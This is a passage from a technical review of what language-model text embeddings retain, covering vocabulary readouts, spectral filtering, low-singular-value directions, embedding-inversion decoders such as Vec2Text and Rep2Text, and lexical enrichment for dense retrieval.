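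The sign of a singular direction is arbitrary, and Miyashita listed only the tokens at the positive end. For Gemma-2-2B, the listed tokens were old English spellings with the long s. Such spellings are rare, so common words may lie at the other end of the same axis, in which case Gemma-2-2B would not be a counterexample.

The finding for the smallest singular values is harder to interpret. If $\log \hat p$ is the vector of logarithms of token frequencies, the component of the average token along $v_i$ is

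$$v_i \cdot \hat h = \frac{a_i \cdot \log \hat p}{\sigma_i}$$

The readout multiplies this component by $\sigma_i$, so the singular value cancels. Removing a direction from $\hat h$ can therefore change the scores a lot even if $\sigma_i$ is tiny. The test shows which score patterns resemble token frequency, but if a pattern's direction has a tiny singular value, the pattern affects a real embedding's list only when the embedding has a very large component along that direction. Testing a constructed vector can't show whether real embeddings have such components.

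Wu and colleagues also report that removing the edge directions of Qwen's matrix affects common tokens much more than rare or randomly chosen ones. This difference may be partly due to their measuring each change relative to the token's score. A token with a frequency of 5% has a log frequency of −3.0, and one with a frequency of one in ten million has −16.1. If the scores are close to these values, a change of 1 counts as 33% for the common token but 6% for the rare one.

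### EmbedFilter

The method that Wu and colleagues built on this finding, EmbedFilter, removes the edge directions from every embedding and keeps those in the middle:

$$\tilde h = \sum_{i=l}^{r} (v_i \cdot h)\, v_i$$

The filter needs only the unembedding matrix and the limits $l$ and $r$, with no training or sample texts. It usually keeps half of the directions. For Mistral, Wu and colleagues moved the start of the kept band to position 128, so a filter that keeps half drops about 128 directions with the largest singular values and 1,920 with the smallest.

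They took one passage, an explanation of the logit lens that mentions "GPT's internal activations", and printed the top six tokens before and after filtering. The last column below gives the number of whole words and commas in each list that occur in the passage with the same capitalization.

| Backbone | Before | After | Matches before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | G, We, quotation mark, The, quotation mark with line break, I | Language, Lens, anguage, eca, agination, Language | 3 and 0 |
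| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | the, comma, a, quotation mark, in, that | activations, neur, ambre, viewpoints, representations, sole | 5 and 1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | comma, the, in, a, opening bracket, and | hidden, activation, hidden, Hidden, lens, activ | 4 and 1 |

The new lists describe the passage better, despite fragments such as "eca" and "ambre", but fewer of their tokens match it exactly. Judged by the number of overlapping tokens, the filter would therefore appear to make the lists worse. Wu and colleagues don't report that number for a larger set of texts, so this comparison is based on a single passage.

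Their main evidence is performance on 49 MTEB tasks. They filtered embeddings made with PromptEOL and Echo. Echo puts the text into the prompt twice and pools the hidden states of the second copy, because those can draw on the whole text.

| Backbone and method | No filter | Half of the directions kept | An eighth kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, PromptEOL | 50.07 | 54.57 | 51.43 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Echo | 46.03 | 52.55 | 49.43 |
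| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, PromptEOL | 55.13 | 56.79 | 56.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Echo | 53.52 | 57.70 | 56.61 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, PromptEOL | 49.47 | 51.50 | 52.35 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Echo | 53.21 | 56.10 | 55.82 |

The filter raised the average in every case, but the gains varied by task. For Qwen with Echo, retrieval rose from 18.15 to 29.65, while classification rose only from 64.86 to 67.37.

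Because the remaining directions are perpendicular, one can store just the numbers $v_i \cdot h$ for $i$ from $l$ to $r$, which shortens the embedding without changing any similarity between filtered vectors. The filter itself changes distances, so Wu and colleagues' description of EmbedFilter as preserving distances is true only of the shortening. The discarded components cannot be recovered from the filtered vector alone.

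### Which directions account for the gain

The ablations, all with Qwen2.5-0.5B and PromptEOL, compare different ways of discarding half of the embedding.

| What is discarded | MTEB average |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.07 |
| Both ends of the spectrum (EmbedFilter) | 54.57 |
| The directions with the smallest singular values | 53.19 |
| The directions with the largest singular values | 47.53 |
| The middle of the spectrum (the inverse filter) | 47.13 |
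| A random half of the original coordinates | 49.27 |
| The directions that most affect common tokens in the average token | 54.19 |

Discarding a random half of the coordinates slightly lowers the score, so the gain does not come from having fewer of them. The inverse filter gives the worst result, which supports the claim that the middle directions matter most for these tasks.

But about 70% of the gain comes from removing the smallest directions alone, and removing only the largest makes the embedding worse than no filter. The largest include the top direction, which tracks token frequency most clearly in LLaMA 2. However, this variant removes 448 of Qwen's 896 directions at once, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of removing the top one. The last row was meant to be the upper limit for the method, yet it scores below EmbedFilter. A direction's effect on common tokens is therefore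 a useful but incomplete guide to what to discard.

Whitening is an older remedy for anisotropy. *ACE* (2026), a study of embeddings for recommendation systems, uses SVD to explain how whitening divides each principal component of the embeddings by its singular value so that no component dominates. Wu and colleagues whitened the same Qwen embeddings, using a set of sentence pairs to estimate the components, and got a score of 53.04. This is close to EmbedFilter's 54.57, even though whitening takes its directions from embeddings rather than the unembedding matrix.

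### One direction or half of them

Both groups find that raw backbone embeddings give high scores to common, uninformative tokens, and that simple linear arithmetic brings more meaningful words to the top. These results support the view that the backbone's vector already contained the information.

Nie and colleagues attribute the common words mainly to one direction, $e_1$, which dominates a collection of embeddings, whereas Wu and colleagues attribute them to directions at both edges of the unembedding matrix's spectrum. Wu and colleagues therefore discard hundreds or thousands of directions. The two accounts may be compatible, because $e_1$ could be a mixture of many of the $v_i$. Projecting $e_1$ onto the edge directions would show how much of it lies there, but neither study reports this.

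The shift also preserves every difference between texts because it adds the same vector to all embeddings, whereas EmbedFilter discards everything along the removed directions, including differences between texts. Nie and colleagues take the size of their shift from a trained embedder, so they are explaining a change that training has already made. EmbedFilter can improve a backbone that hasn't been trained as an embedder, and its benchmark gains show that removing directions helps with actual tasks.

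### What ten tokens cannot show

The full set of scores contains much more information than the list. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) points out that a model's scores, though there is one for each token, can vary in at most $d$ independent ways, where $d$ is the length of the hidden state. If the unembedding matrix has full column rank, meaning that no direction gives zero scores for all tokens, they vary in exactly $d$ ways, and the scores determine the embedding:

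$$h = W^{+}(Wh)$$

LLaMA 2's 7-billion-parameter model, for instance, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Someone with exact scores for all the tokens could recover the entire embedding, including any information about the lowest-ranked words.

A ranked top-ten list discards nearly all of this. There are 32,000 possibilities for the first place, 31,999 for the second, and so on, so the list can carry at most

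$$\log_2(32{,}000 \times 31{,}999 \times \dots \times 31{,}991) \approx 150 \text{ bits}$$

The embedding takes up 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number. Not all of those bits hold useful information, but the list is still too small to represent everything the vector could. Even a sequence of 11 arbitrary tokens needs about 165 bits. Ordinary sentences are more predictable and need fewer bits per token, but real lists also waste much of their capacity. When the top five tokens for "I like apples" are all forms of "apple", the last four add little information.

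A word can also leave traces in directions that hardly affect any score. Cancedda calls the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values "dark", by analogy with dark matter. In GPT-2 small, Stolfo and colleagues found that about a dozen of the 768 singular values are close to zero. Some units in the last layer add large values almost entirely along these directions. The final normalisation then divides the whole hidden state by a larger number, which makes the prediction less confident but hardly changes the order of the tokens.

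Dark directions can affect an embedding's similarities even if they don't affect its list. Suppose two embeddings share a visible part of length 1, and their dark parts also have length 1 but are perpendicular to each other. Their top tokens are practically identical, but their cosine similarity is 0.5. Dark directions also make it hard to recover an embedding from its scores. If a direction has a singular value of 0.001, an error of 0.01 in the scores can become an error of 10 in the recovered component. In practice, even the full set of scores must be extremely precise to determine the dark part.

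Cancedda concluded that dark directions mainly make the first position an attention sink, which receives attention when there is nothing useful to collect elsewhere. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) tested whether dark directions also carry information about the text at other positions, leaving the first one unchanged. They gave models 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 again, and swapped the dark parts of hidden states between different sequences. In Qwen3-8B, swaps in most of the early and middle layers reduced copying accuracy nearly to zero. A control swap of middle directions, chosen to do the same general damage to the model's predictions, left copying largely intact.

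They found a similar pattern with passages that contradict a well-known fact. Without shuffling, Qwen3-8B gave the passage's answer a higher probability than the real one in 88% of cases. Shuffling the dark parts between positions in layers 20 to 23 reduced this to 22%, while the control reduced it only to 81%. The same shuffling had almost no effect on factual questions without a passage. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share fell only from 83% to 65%. The dark directions therefore help these models use the words in their input, though how much varies by model.

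These experiments changed hidden states in the middle of the model, where dark content can still affect the scores through later layers. No layers follow a last-layer embedding, so its readout leaves out most of any dark content it contains. Wu and colleagues' ablation suggests that much of the content in the lower half of the spectrum is unhelpful for embedding tasks, at least in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but it doesn't test whether that content identifies words. A word's absence from the top ten therefore doesn't prove that the embedding has lost it. A more direct test would train one decoder to predict a text's words from the dark components alone and compare it with another trained on the whole embedding.

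## Trained decoders: recovering words that the token list does not show

A trained decoder can recover words from an embedding even when the backbone's output layer can't. Researchers embed many texts and train a second model, the decoder, to produce each text, or a list of its words, from the vector alone. They then test the decoder on new texts.

A decoder may fail to recover words that a better decoder might have found in the same vector. It can also fill in words that the vector doesn't contain, because it has learned what texts usually look like, so some of its correct words may not come from the vector.

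The test also needs a limit on the computation used to train the decoder. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, points out that a model gives practically every text in a finite collection its own vector, so in principle a lookup table could turn each vector back into its text. Badger therefore counts a text as recoverable only if finding the inverse mapping takes a feasible amount of computation, set at no more than about 96 hours on a V100 graphics processor.

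### A linear map to word counts

FLiP, the decoder that Kesiraju and colleagues built, is a close relative of the readout. It also multiplies the embedding by one matrix and ranks words by score, but it learns the matrix. For an embedding $h$ of $d$ numbers, it predicts a probability for every word:

$$\theta = \text{softmax}(b + W h), \qquad W = AB$$

The matrix $B$ turns the embedding into $r$ numbers, $A$ has one row of $r$ numbers per word, and $b$ holds one extra number per word. The vocabulary has 100,000 lowercase whole words, so word fragments don't appear in the lists. If $x_w$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in the sentence, regardless of word order, training maximizes the sum of $x_w \log \theta_w$ over all words and sentences, minus a penalty on the weights.

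Kesiraju and colleagues measure accuracy as the share of the top $K$ words that occur in the sentence, where $K$ is the number of words in the sentence that are also in the vocabulary. Function words count as much as names. The measure is close to the Local Alignment Rate, but it uses whole words instead of tokens.

Kesiraju and colleagues first tested SONAR, an encoder that places speech and text from many languages in one space. On English sentences from Mozilla's Common Voice collection, FLiP reached 77.3% for text embeddings. A version that learned $W$ directly, without splitting it into $A$ and $B$, reached 59.5%. With $r = d$, both versions can represent the same matrices, so the 18-point gap comes entirely from training. They suggest that learning a product of matrices steers training towards simpler solutions. Testing only the version without the split would have made the embeddings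 appear to hold far fewer words.

They also compared three embedding models on proceedings of the European Parliament. One is Gemini Embedding, which Google initialized from a decoder-only model. It uses attention in both directions and mean pooling. Another is LaBSE, a multilingual BERT-type encoder. For each model, they trained one decoder to produce the English words from the embedding of either the English sentence or its German translation.

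| Embedding model | English words recovered from the English sentence | English words recovered from the German translation |
|---|---|---|
| SONAR | 69.4% | 55.0% |
| LaBSE | 60.2% | 50.2% |
| Gemini Embedding | 60.9% | 49.6% |

Kesiraju and colleagues used a short version of the Gemini vectors, with 768 numbers instead of the default 3,072, while SONAR's vectors have 1,024. The first column therefore doesn't show that an embedder made from a decoder keeps fewer words than SONAR.

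The German sentences in the second column don't contain the English words, apart from names and a few shared spellings, yet the decoder recovers about half of them. Some are words like "the", which are a safe guess for any sentence, but others must come from the content. A linear decoder can therefore recover a word that the embedder never received, so Gemini's score of 60.9% doesn't mean that the vector records 60.9% of the words themselves. The 11-point gap between the columns only roughly indicates how much the English wording adds, because the German embeddings may also represent the content less well.

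### Why names rise when the frequency term goes

The number $b_w$ is the same for every sentence. Kesiraju and colleagues found that it typically approximates the logarithm of the word's overall frequency, which raises the scores of common words. Suppose "was" makes up 1% of all words and the decoder gives it a probability of 2% for a particular sentence, while "staten" makes up 0.0001% of all words and gets 1%. With the frequency term, "was" ranks higher. Without it, and ignoring a constant shared by all words, the score is roughly the logarithm of the decoder's probability divided by the word's overall frequency, which is 0.7 for "was" and 9.2 for "staten".

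Removing $b$ after training raised the recall of names on English speech embeddings, although the vectors and the matrix stayed the same. For one sentence about someone born in Brooklyn, New York, and raised on Staten Island, the top five words were "brooklyn", "born", "raised", "was" and "in". The words of the other two place names appeared only when the list was extended to ten. As with the shift along the first principal component, the names were already in the scores but ranked below words that score well on all inputs.

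### Recovering whole passages

Word counts leave out word order, so other decoders try to write out the text itself. The best-known is Vec2Text, which Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. It works in rounds:

1. A first model, with about 235 million parameters, turns the embedding into a guess at the text.
2. The embedder under study turns the guess into a vector.
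3. A second model of the same size receives the target vector, the guess's vector, the difference between them and the guess itself, and writes a corrected text.
4. The last two steps repeat up to 50 times. In the strongest setting, the method keeps several candidates and continues with those whose vectors are closest to the target.

Morris and colleagues counted exact reconstructions and measured word recovery by token F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the reconstruction's tokens that are in the original) and recall (the share of the original's tokens that are in the reconstruction). For 32-token passages embedded with GTR-base, an encoder built on T5, the first guess had a token F1 of 67 out of 100 and was never exactly right. After 50 rounds with several candidates, token F1 was 99 and 92% of the passages were exact. Both results came from the same vectors, so judging by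 the first guess alone would have badly understated how much of the text could be recovered from them.

Longer texts are harder to recover. For OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, token F1 fell from 96 for passages of about 32 tokens to 84 for passages of about 81 tokens, and the share of exact matches fell from 60.9% to 8.0%. Across different kinds of text collections, token F1 fell from 98.6 for questions of 16 tokens to 51.5 for news articles cut off at 128 tokens.

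As texts get longer, exact recovery falls much faster than word recovery, partly because an exact match requires every token to be right. If each token is right with probability 0.97, independently of the others, a text of 32 tokens is entirely right 38% of the time and a text of 81 tokens only 8% of the time. An embedding can therefore keep most of the words even when the rate of exact matches is low.

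Morris and colleagues also added a little random noise to GTR's vectors. The decoder's BLEU score, which measures matching word sequences, dropped to 13% of its former value, while retrieval quality fell by only 2%. Their decoder relied on small numerical differences that hardly matter for ranking documents. A decoder trained on noisy vectors might have done better, but the result suggests that recoverable wording may not benefit the embedding's users.

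### The last token of an unmodified language model

GTR was trained to produce vectors that represent whole texts, but an ordinary decoder-only model is not trained to make its last-token state do this. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a passage this state retains. They trained a small network, the adapter, to turn the state into a row of vectors, usually as many as the passage has tokens. A second language model, whose weights stay fixed, receives these vectors in place of word vectors and writes the passage. They trained the adapter on 640,000 Wikipedia passages and tested it on 1,000 others.

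With Llama-3.1-8B as the decoder and passages of 16 tokens, ROUGE-1 at the best layer of each model studied was 0.64 for Gemma-7B, 0.55 for Mistral-7B and 0.48 for Llama-3.1-8B itself. ROUGE-1 is an F-measure for single words, similar to token F1, and ranges from 0 to 1. The best layer was near the end of Gemma-7B, in the middle of Mistral-7B and in the first third of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 30 of Llama's 32, ROUGE-1 fell to 0.40, so fewer words can be recovered from an embedding taken near the end of that model than from one taken at layer 10.

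The next table shows the effect of length at layer 10. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. For the last column, the language model GPT-4.1-mini rated how well the reconstruction kept the topic.

| Tokens in the passage | Model (both source and decoder) | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| 16 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| 64 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
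| 16 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 128 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| 256 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.68 |

The decoded text preserves the topic much better than the words. ROUGE-1 may even overstate word recovery for the longest passages, since any two English texts of 256 tokens share words like "the" and "of". That could be why ROUGE-1 stays at 0.30 while the topic score keeps falling.

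Zhao and colleagues also trained Vec2Text on last-token states from Mistral-7B, for passages of up to 32 tokens. Its ROUGE-1 was 0.38, compared with 0.41 for Rep2Text, and 50 rounds of correction didn't improve Vec2Text's score. At that length, Vec2Text had recovered 92% of passages exactly from GTR embeddings. Training details may explain some of the difference, but it is large enough to suggest that an unmodified language model's state is much harder to turn back into text than a trained embedder's vector.

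### Tests of a frozen encoder

Badger ran a stricter version of this test. He froze a model, took the last-layer state at the last token, and trained a decoder to regenerate the input from that state alone. A token counts as correct only if it appears at the right position. The table gives the share of correct tokens on educational web pages.

| Frozen model | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
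|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 40.2% | 11.6% | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 34.8% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 35.7% | 12.7% | 6.6% | 5.6% |

The figures for 512 tokens show almost no recovery of the input. In a parallel experiment with small transformers that Badger trained himself, a decoder attached to an encoder with random weights got 4.7% of the tokens right, probably by predicting very common tokens everywhere. A model trained on next-token prediction reached 5.0%, and one with additional contrastive training for retrieval reached 5.3%.

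The size of the vector was not the obstacle. Badger also trained autoencoders, in which an encoder and a decoder learn together to reproduce the input from a single vector. A transformer autoencoder got 95.4% of the tokens right at 256 tokens and 43.3% at 512. Autoencoders also provide a check on the method, because their own decoders show how much their vectors hold. When Badger froze an autoencoder's encoder and trained a new decoder on its vectors for 512-token inputs, accuracy was 33.5%. The method thus missed more than a fifth of what a jointly trained decoder could recover, but it still clearly showed that the vectors held a lot of information.

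Badger's scoring is too strict for measuring lexical content. If a decoder reproduced a passage but left out the second word, all later words would be one place off and nearly all would count as wrong. Rep2Text's measure ignores position and gives 0.36 at 64 tokens, where Badger's tests give 11–13%. Badger's results are strong evidence that nobody can reconstruct a long text in order from these vectors, but weaker evidence that the vectors have lost the words. The three pretrained models in the table also had no training as embedders.

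### Current embedders built on decoders

For Qwen3 Embedding, the most direct figures come from an undated model card, *Qwen3 T5 Inversion Model*, which describes a Vec2Text-type decoder. The decoder was trained on one million sentences embedded with the 8-billion-parameter model. On 200 new sentences, token F1 was 0.64 and eight reconstructions (4%) were exact. These results are close to those of the original Vec2Text on GTR embeddings before any correction.

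*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) reports higher accuracies, using trained decoders that start with 32 masked positions and fill them in, guided by the embedding. Token accuracy was 81.3% for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedder and 78.8% for Google's EmbeddingGemma. Xiao states that these accuracies are on the training data, so they don't show how well the decoders handle new texts. Xiao also reconstructed one sentence in ten languages and embedded the reconstructions. Even with the best decoding method for each embedder, their average cosine similarity to the original embedding was only 0.59 for Qwen3 and 0.62 for EmbeddingGemma.

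Another approach needs no decoder for the particular embedder. In *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) used a language model to generate continuations of a text, embedded each one, and kept those whose vectors were closest to the target. In further passes, they prompted the language model for sentences similar to the best result so far. For 32-token passages embedded with GTE-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct, which comes from a decoder-only model, the search found texts with a cosine similarity of 0.90 to the target but a token F1 of only 23. Texts with mostly different words can therefore have very similar embeddings, at least when a search selects for that similarity.

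Zhang and colleagues then passed the candidate texts to a correction model, which rewrote them without access to the embedding. Token F1 rose 27 points to 50, while the cosine fell to 0.81. The correction model had been trained on 400 web passages and their imperfect reconstructions, all made with a different embedder. The gain in F1 comes from both clues in the candidate texts and the model's knowledge of what such passages usually look like, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how much each contributed.

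### Does the decoder guess the words?

One of Rep2Text's test passages introduces Phil LaMarr as an American actor, voice actor, comedian and writer born on January 24, 1967. From the last-token state of Llama-3.1-8B, the adapted Vec2Text produced a passage about David A. Smith, an American actor, voice actor and writer born on December 16, 1964. The name and date are wrong, but token F1 is still 0.43. Once the vector indicates a biography of an American actor, a decoder trained on Wikipedia can supply much of the standard opening by itself.

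To measure what such knowledge can achieve without the vector, Zhao and colleagues trained an adapter on states paired with unrelated passages. Token F1 fell from 0.477 to 0.091. The training loss rose from 1.33 to 3.08, a difference of about 2.5 bits per token, or 40 bits for a passage of 16 tokens. This difference only roughly estimates what the state contributes, because the loss includes a correction against overconfidence. In another version, the decoder had to write the words of each passage in reverse order, which makes a habit of fluent writing much less useful, and token F1 was still 0.423.

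Other studies have comparable controls. Xiao's tested a language model without the embedding, which got 2.1% of the tokens right, and Badger's used the encoder with random weights. Like a shuffled baseline, these controls show that the output depends on the vector, but they don't show that the vector supplied the words rather than just the topic. The LaMarr passage would pass all of them. None of these studies includes a same-topic control, such as a comparison with the opening of another actor's biography.

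Details that nobody could infer from the topic provide a better test. Morris and colleagues used clinical notes in which other researchers had replaced the patients' names with invented ones. Vec2Text recovered 89% of the full names from GTR embeddings of 32-token notes, up from 11% in its first guess. Nobody could infer an invented name from symptoms, so the vectors must have contained the names. Evidence of this kind for decoder-based embedders is only scattered. An email in Zhang and colleagues' study mentions St. Lucie County, printing, and a picture that makes money. The search produced "Congratulations St Lucie printing. yes my picture making the money so exciting now" from the email's GTE-Qwen2 embedding. The grammar is poor, but the place name is right, even though the search started from only a request for a story.

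Exact matches are also hard to explain by guessing alone. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained Vec2Text on GTR and on two commercial embedders of undisclosed design. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, five rounds of correction recovered 24.5% of general instructions of 60 to 80 characters exactly, ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces. A decoder without the vector would hardly ever guess the right instruction. But a decoder needs less information from the vector when the wording is predictable. The same procedure recovered 47.4% of health instructions in that length range exactly, and Elaasar and Lopes suspect that repeated phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" helped. They ran no control with shuffled or missing embeddings.

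Their study includes paraphrases, which could separate wording from meaning. A language model rewrote each general instruction in clearly different words, and the decoder recovered 19.8% of the new versions exactly. If the embedder kept only the meaning, both versions would get nearly the same vector, and the decoder would write the same text for both. It could then recover at most one version of each pair, so the rates for the originals and the paraphrases could not add up to more than 100%. They add up to 44.3%, which is consistent with an embedder that keeps only the meaning. The number of pairs in which the decoder recovered both versions exactly would settle the question, because recovering both requires information about the wording.

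Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, recovered text without a trained decoder by searching for the input whose last-layer hidden states in GPT-2 match a given set. They recovered content words almost perfectly, and most failures were frequent function words, whose token vectors lie close together. This suggests that the method didn't rely on guessing from knowledge of language, since function words should then have been among the easiest to recover. The result doesn't carry over directly to embeddings, because the search used the hidden states at all positions, while an embedding pools them into one vector.

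### Vectors made to reproduce one text

Some vectors allow perfect recovery of long passages because they were trained for that purpose. In *Memory Tokens* (2025), Sastre and Rosá added a new token with a random vector to a language model's vocabulary. They then adjusted only this vector, in up to 3,000 steps, until the model wrote out a chosen text when given the token. Each text needed its own separately trained vector.

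With Llama 3.1 8B, whose token vectors have 4,096 numbers, this worked for all 60 passages in three collections, including 20 Spanish ones averaging 237 tokens. Smaller models did worse. On 20 English passages of about 213 tokens, Llama 3.2 1B reproduced one in full and GPT-2 none. Llama 3.2 1B still had an average accuracy of 60% on these passages, but Sastre and Rosá gave it the correct preceding tokens before scoring each prediction, so much of that accuracy could come from ordinary next-token prediction. This scoring method doesn't affect the number of complete reproductions, because a model that predicts every token correctly from the correct preceding tokens will also write the whole text by itself.

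These results show how much text a single vector can make a language model produce, not how much of a text remains in the vector that an embedder computes by reading it. The memory vector comes from repeated comparison with the text, which took Llama 3.1 8B about 700 steps on average for English passages of about 213 tokens. An embedder computes its vector in one pass, and contrastive training doesn't reward it for making the text recoverable. Badger's autoencoders also compute the vector in one pass, but they are trained to reproduce the text exactly, and they retain far more of it than language models or retrieval models of the same size.

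## Retrieval tests: what the listed tokens can do in place of the embedding

A trained decoder may recover words from an embedding even if those words don't affect which documents the embedding retrieves. Retrieval tests measure that effect more directly. A program ranks a collection of documents for each query, and its score depends on how high it ranks the relevant ones. If the ranking stays good when aligned tokens replace the embedding, those tokens carry much of the information the embedding contributes to search.

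A retrieval test also includes something like a shuffled baseline, because each document competes with all the others in the collection. A token with the same weight in every document's list can't change the ranking. Some competitors usually share the relevant document's topic, so matching the broad topic isn't enough to rank that document first.

### Matching words and matching vectors

Sparse retrieval scores a document by the words it shares with the query, each with its own weight. It represents the document as a vector with one entry for every word in the vocabulary, and nearly all entries are zero. Dense retrieval scores a document by how similar its embedding is to the query's, so it can match "doctor" with "physician".

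The standard sparse method is BM25, from the 1990s. A document's score is the sum of a contribution $c_t$ from each query word $t$ that occurs in it:

$$c_t = \text{IDF}_t \cdot \frac{(k_1+1)\,m}{m + k_1 L}, \qquad L = (1-b) + b \cdot \frac{\text{document length}}{\text{average length}}$$

$$\text{IDF}_t = \log\frac{N - N_t + 0.5}{N_t + 0.5}$$

Here $m$ is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and $k_1$ and $b$ are adjustable constants. The inverse document frequency (IDF) is high for words that appear in only a small fraction of the collection, where $N_t$ is the number of documents containing the word and $N$ is the total number of documents. In a collection of 5,000, a word found in 10 documents has an IDF of 6.2 and a word found in 2,000 has an IDF of 0.4. Each additional occurrence of a word adds less to the score, so with $k_1 = 1.2$ and a document of average length,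 ten occurrences count about twice as much as one.

BM25 can match only words that both texts contain. SPLADE, a family of sparse retrievers first built on BERT, can also give weight to words that a text lacks. It applies the model's output layer at every position and keeps each token's highest score:

$$w_t = \max_j\, \log\big(1 + \max(0,\, s_{t,j})\big)$$

where $s_{t,j}$ is the score of token $t$ at position $j$. The result resembles a vocabulary readout, but developers train SPLADE so that these weights retrieve the right documents, with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero.

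Most of the results below use nDCG@10, which adds up the relevance of the first ten documents, giving less weight to lower ranks, and divides by the total for the best possible order. A query with one relevant document scores 1 if that document comes first, 0.5 if third, and 0 if below tenth.

### The words that question and passage share

Ram and colleagues studied DPR, the BERT-based retriever, on Natural Questions, a collection of real questions with Wikipedia passages that answer them. They passed the question and passage embeddings through BERT's complete output layer to get a ranked list of tokens for each. They then checked how many of the tokens shared by a question and its answering passage, excluding function words and punctuation, were near the top of each list.

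| Model and list length | Shared tokens found in the question's list | Shared tokens found in the passage's list |
|---|---|---|
| BERT before retrieval training, top 20 | 16% | 8% |
| DPR, top 20 | 63% | 53% |
| DPR, top 100 | 78% | 69% |

Retrieval training therefore moved these words far up, although the training loss never used the output layer. For 71% of the questions, the first token in the question's list occurs in both the question and the passage.

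DPR doesn't rank all of a passage's words equally high in the passage's list. Ram and colleagues scored each token by the reciprocal of its rank, so a token ranked first scores 100%. The average score was 26.1% for tokens shared with the question but 3.0% for all the passage's tokens. They conclude that the passage encoder implicitly predicts which words will appear in questions. The averages would also fit an encoder that simply favours words naming the passage's subject, since people tend to use those words in their questions.

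Nearly 14% of the top five tokens for a question are absent from the question but present in the passage. For "How many judges currently serve on the Supreme court?", the list includes "justices", the usual word for these judges, and "nine", the answer. Counting overlap with the question would score both as misses, yet they are useful for finding the passage.

### Token amnesia

DPR does badly on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about people, places and other named things. For example, it fails to retrieve the right passage for "Where was Michael Jack born?" The token "michael" ranks low in that passage's readout, even though it appears in the title. Ram and colleagues call this token amnesia.

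To test whether it accompanies failed retrieval, they selected questions for which BM25 ranked a correct passage in its top five, meaning that the shared words were enough to find the passage. They recorded the rank of the lowest-ranked shared token in each readout. This token typically ranked much higher when DPR also retrieved the passage in its top five than when DPR failed. The pattern appeared in the readouts of both passages and questions, but was clearer for passages.

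The low rank is correlated with the failure but may not cause it. For example, DPR may have learned little about an obscure person, which could both lower the name's rank in the readout and put the passage's embedding in the wrong place.

### Adding the words back

Ram and colleagues then changed the embeddings. Their method, lexical enrichment, needs no further training of the retriever:

1. For every token in the vocabulary, an optimizer finds a vector that makes BERT's output layer give that token nearly all the probability.
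2. Whitening evens out the spread of these vectors.
3. For each question or passage, the method averages the vectors of its tokens, weighted by IDF so that rare words count more.
4. It scales the average to length one, multiplies it by a constant $\lambda$ and adds it to the original embedding.

They tried this on DPR and two other retrievers of the same size, S-MPNet and Spider. The table shows scores before and after enrichment. For the first three collections, the score is the percentage of questions with an answer in the first 20 passages. For BEIR, a group of varied retrieval tasks, it is nDCG@10 on a scale of 0 to 100.

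| Retriever | EntityQuestions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | BEIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 49.7 → 65.4 | 48.9 → 59.7 | 69.0 → 75.3 | 21.4 → 26.4 |
| S-MPNet | 57.6 → 68.5 | 65.5 → 69.0 | 77.6 → 78.9 | 43.1 → 44.1 |
| Spider | 66.3 → 68.9 | 61.0 → 62.8 | 75.8 → 76.3 | 27.4 → 29.5 |
| BM25 on BERT's tokens | 66.2 | 70.0 | 75.8 | 41.6 |
| BM25 on whole words | 71.4 | 71.2 | 76.4 | 42.9 |

This is an intervention, so it shows that adding information about words improves retrieval. The gain is largest where names matter most. On the development set of Natural Questions, which DPR was trained for, the top-20 score rose only from 78.1 to 79.4, and the share of questions with a correct first result fell slightly.

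The intervention doesn't show that the original embeddings had lost the words. Write $e$ for an original embedding and $\ell$ for the added lexical vector of length one, with subscripts for question and passage. DPR compares texts by dot product, so the new score is

$$(e_q + \lambda \ell_q)\cdot(e_p + \lambda \ell_p) = e_q \cdot e_p + \lambda\,(e_q \cdot \ell_p + \ell_q \cdot e_p) + \lambda^2\, \ell_q \cdot \ell_p$$

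The last term measures how well the words of the two texts match and doesn't depend on the retriever's embeddings. Much of the improvement could come from this term, which is like running a word-matching search engine alongside DPR. On EntityQuestions, enriched DPR does score close to BM25 on the same tokens (65.4 against 66.2). But enriched S-MPNet and Spider beat that version of BM25, so for them the combination works better than either part alone.

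The gain also depends on how the tokens are weighted. When Ram and colleagues weighted all tokens equally instead of by IDF, DPR's score on the EntityQuestions development set fell from 65.2 to 57.7, losing about half of its gain over the original 50.4. One could test token amnesia itself by adding only the tokens that rank low in a passage's readout and comparing the result with adding only those that rank high. If amnesia causes the failures, the low-ranked tokens should help much more.

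### Replacing the document's embedding with a list

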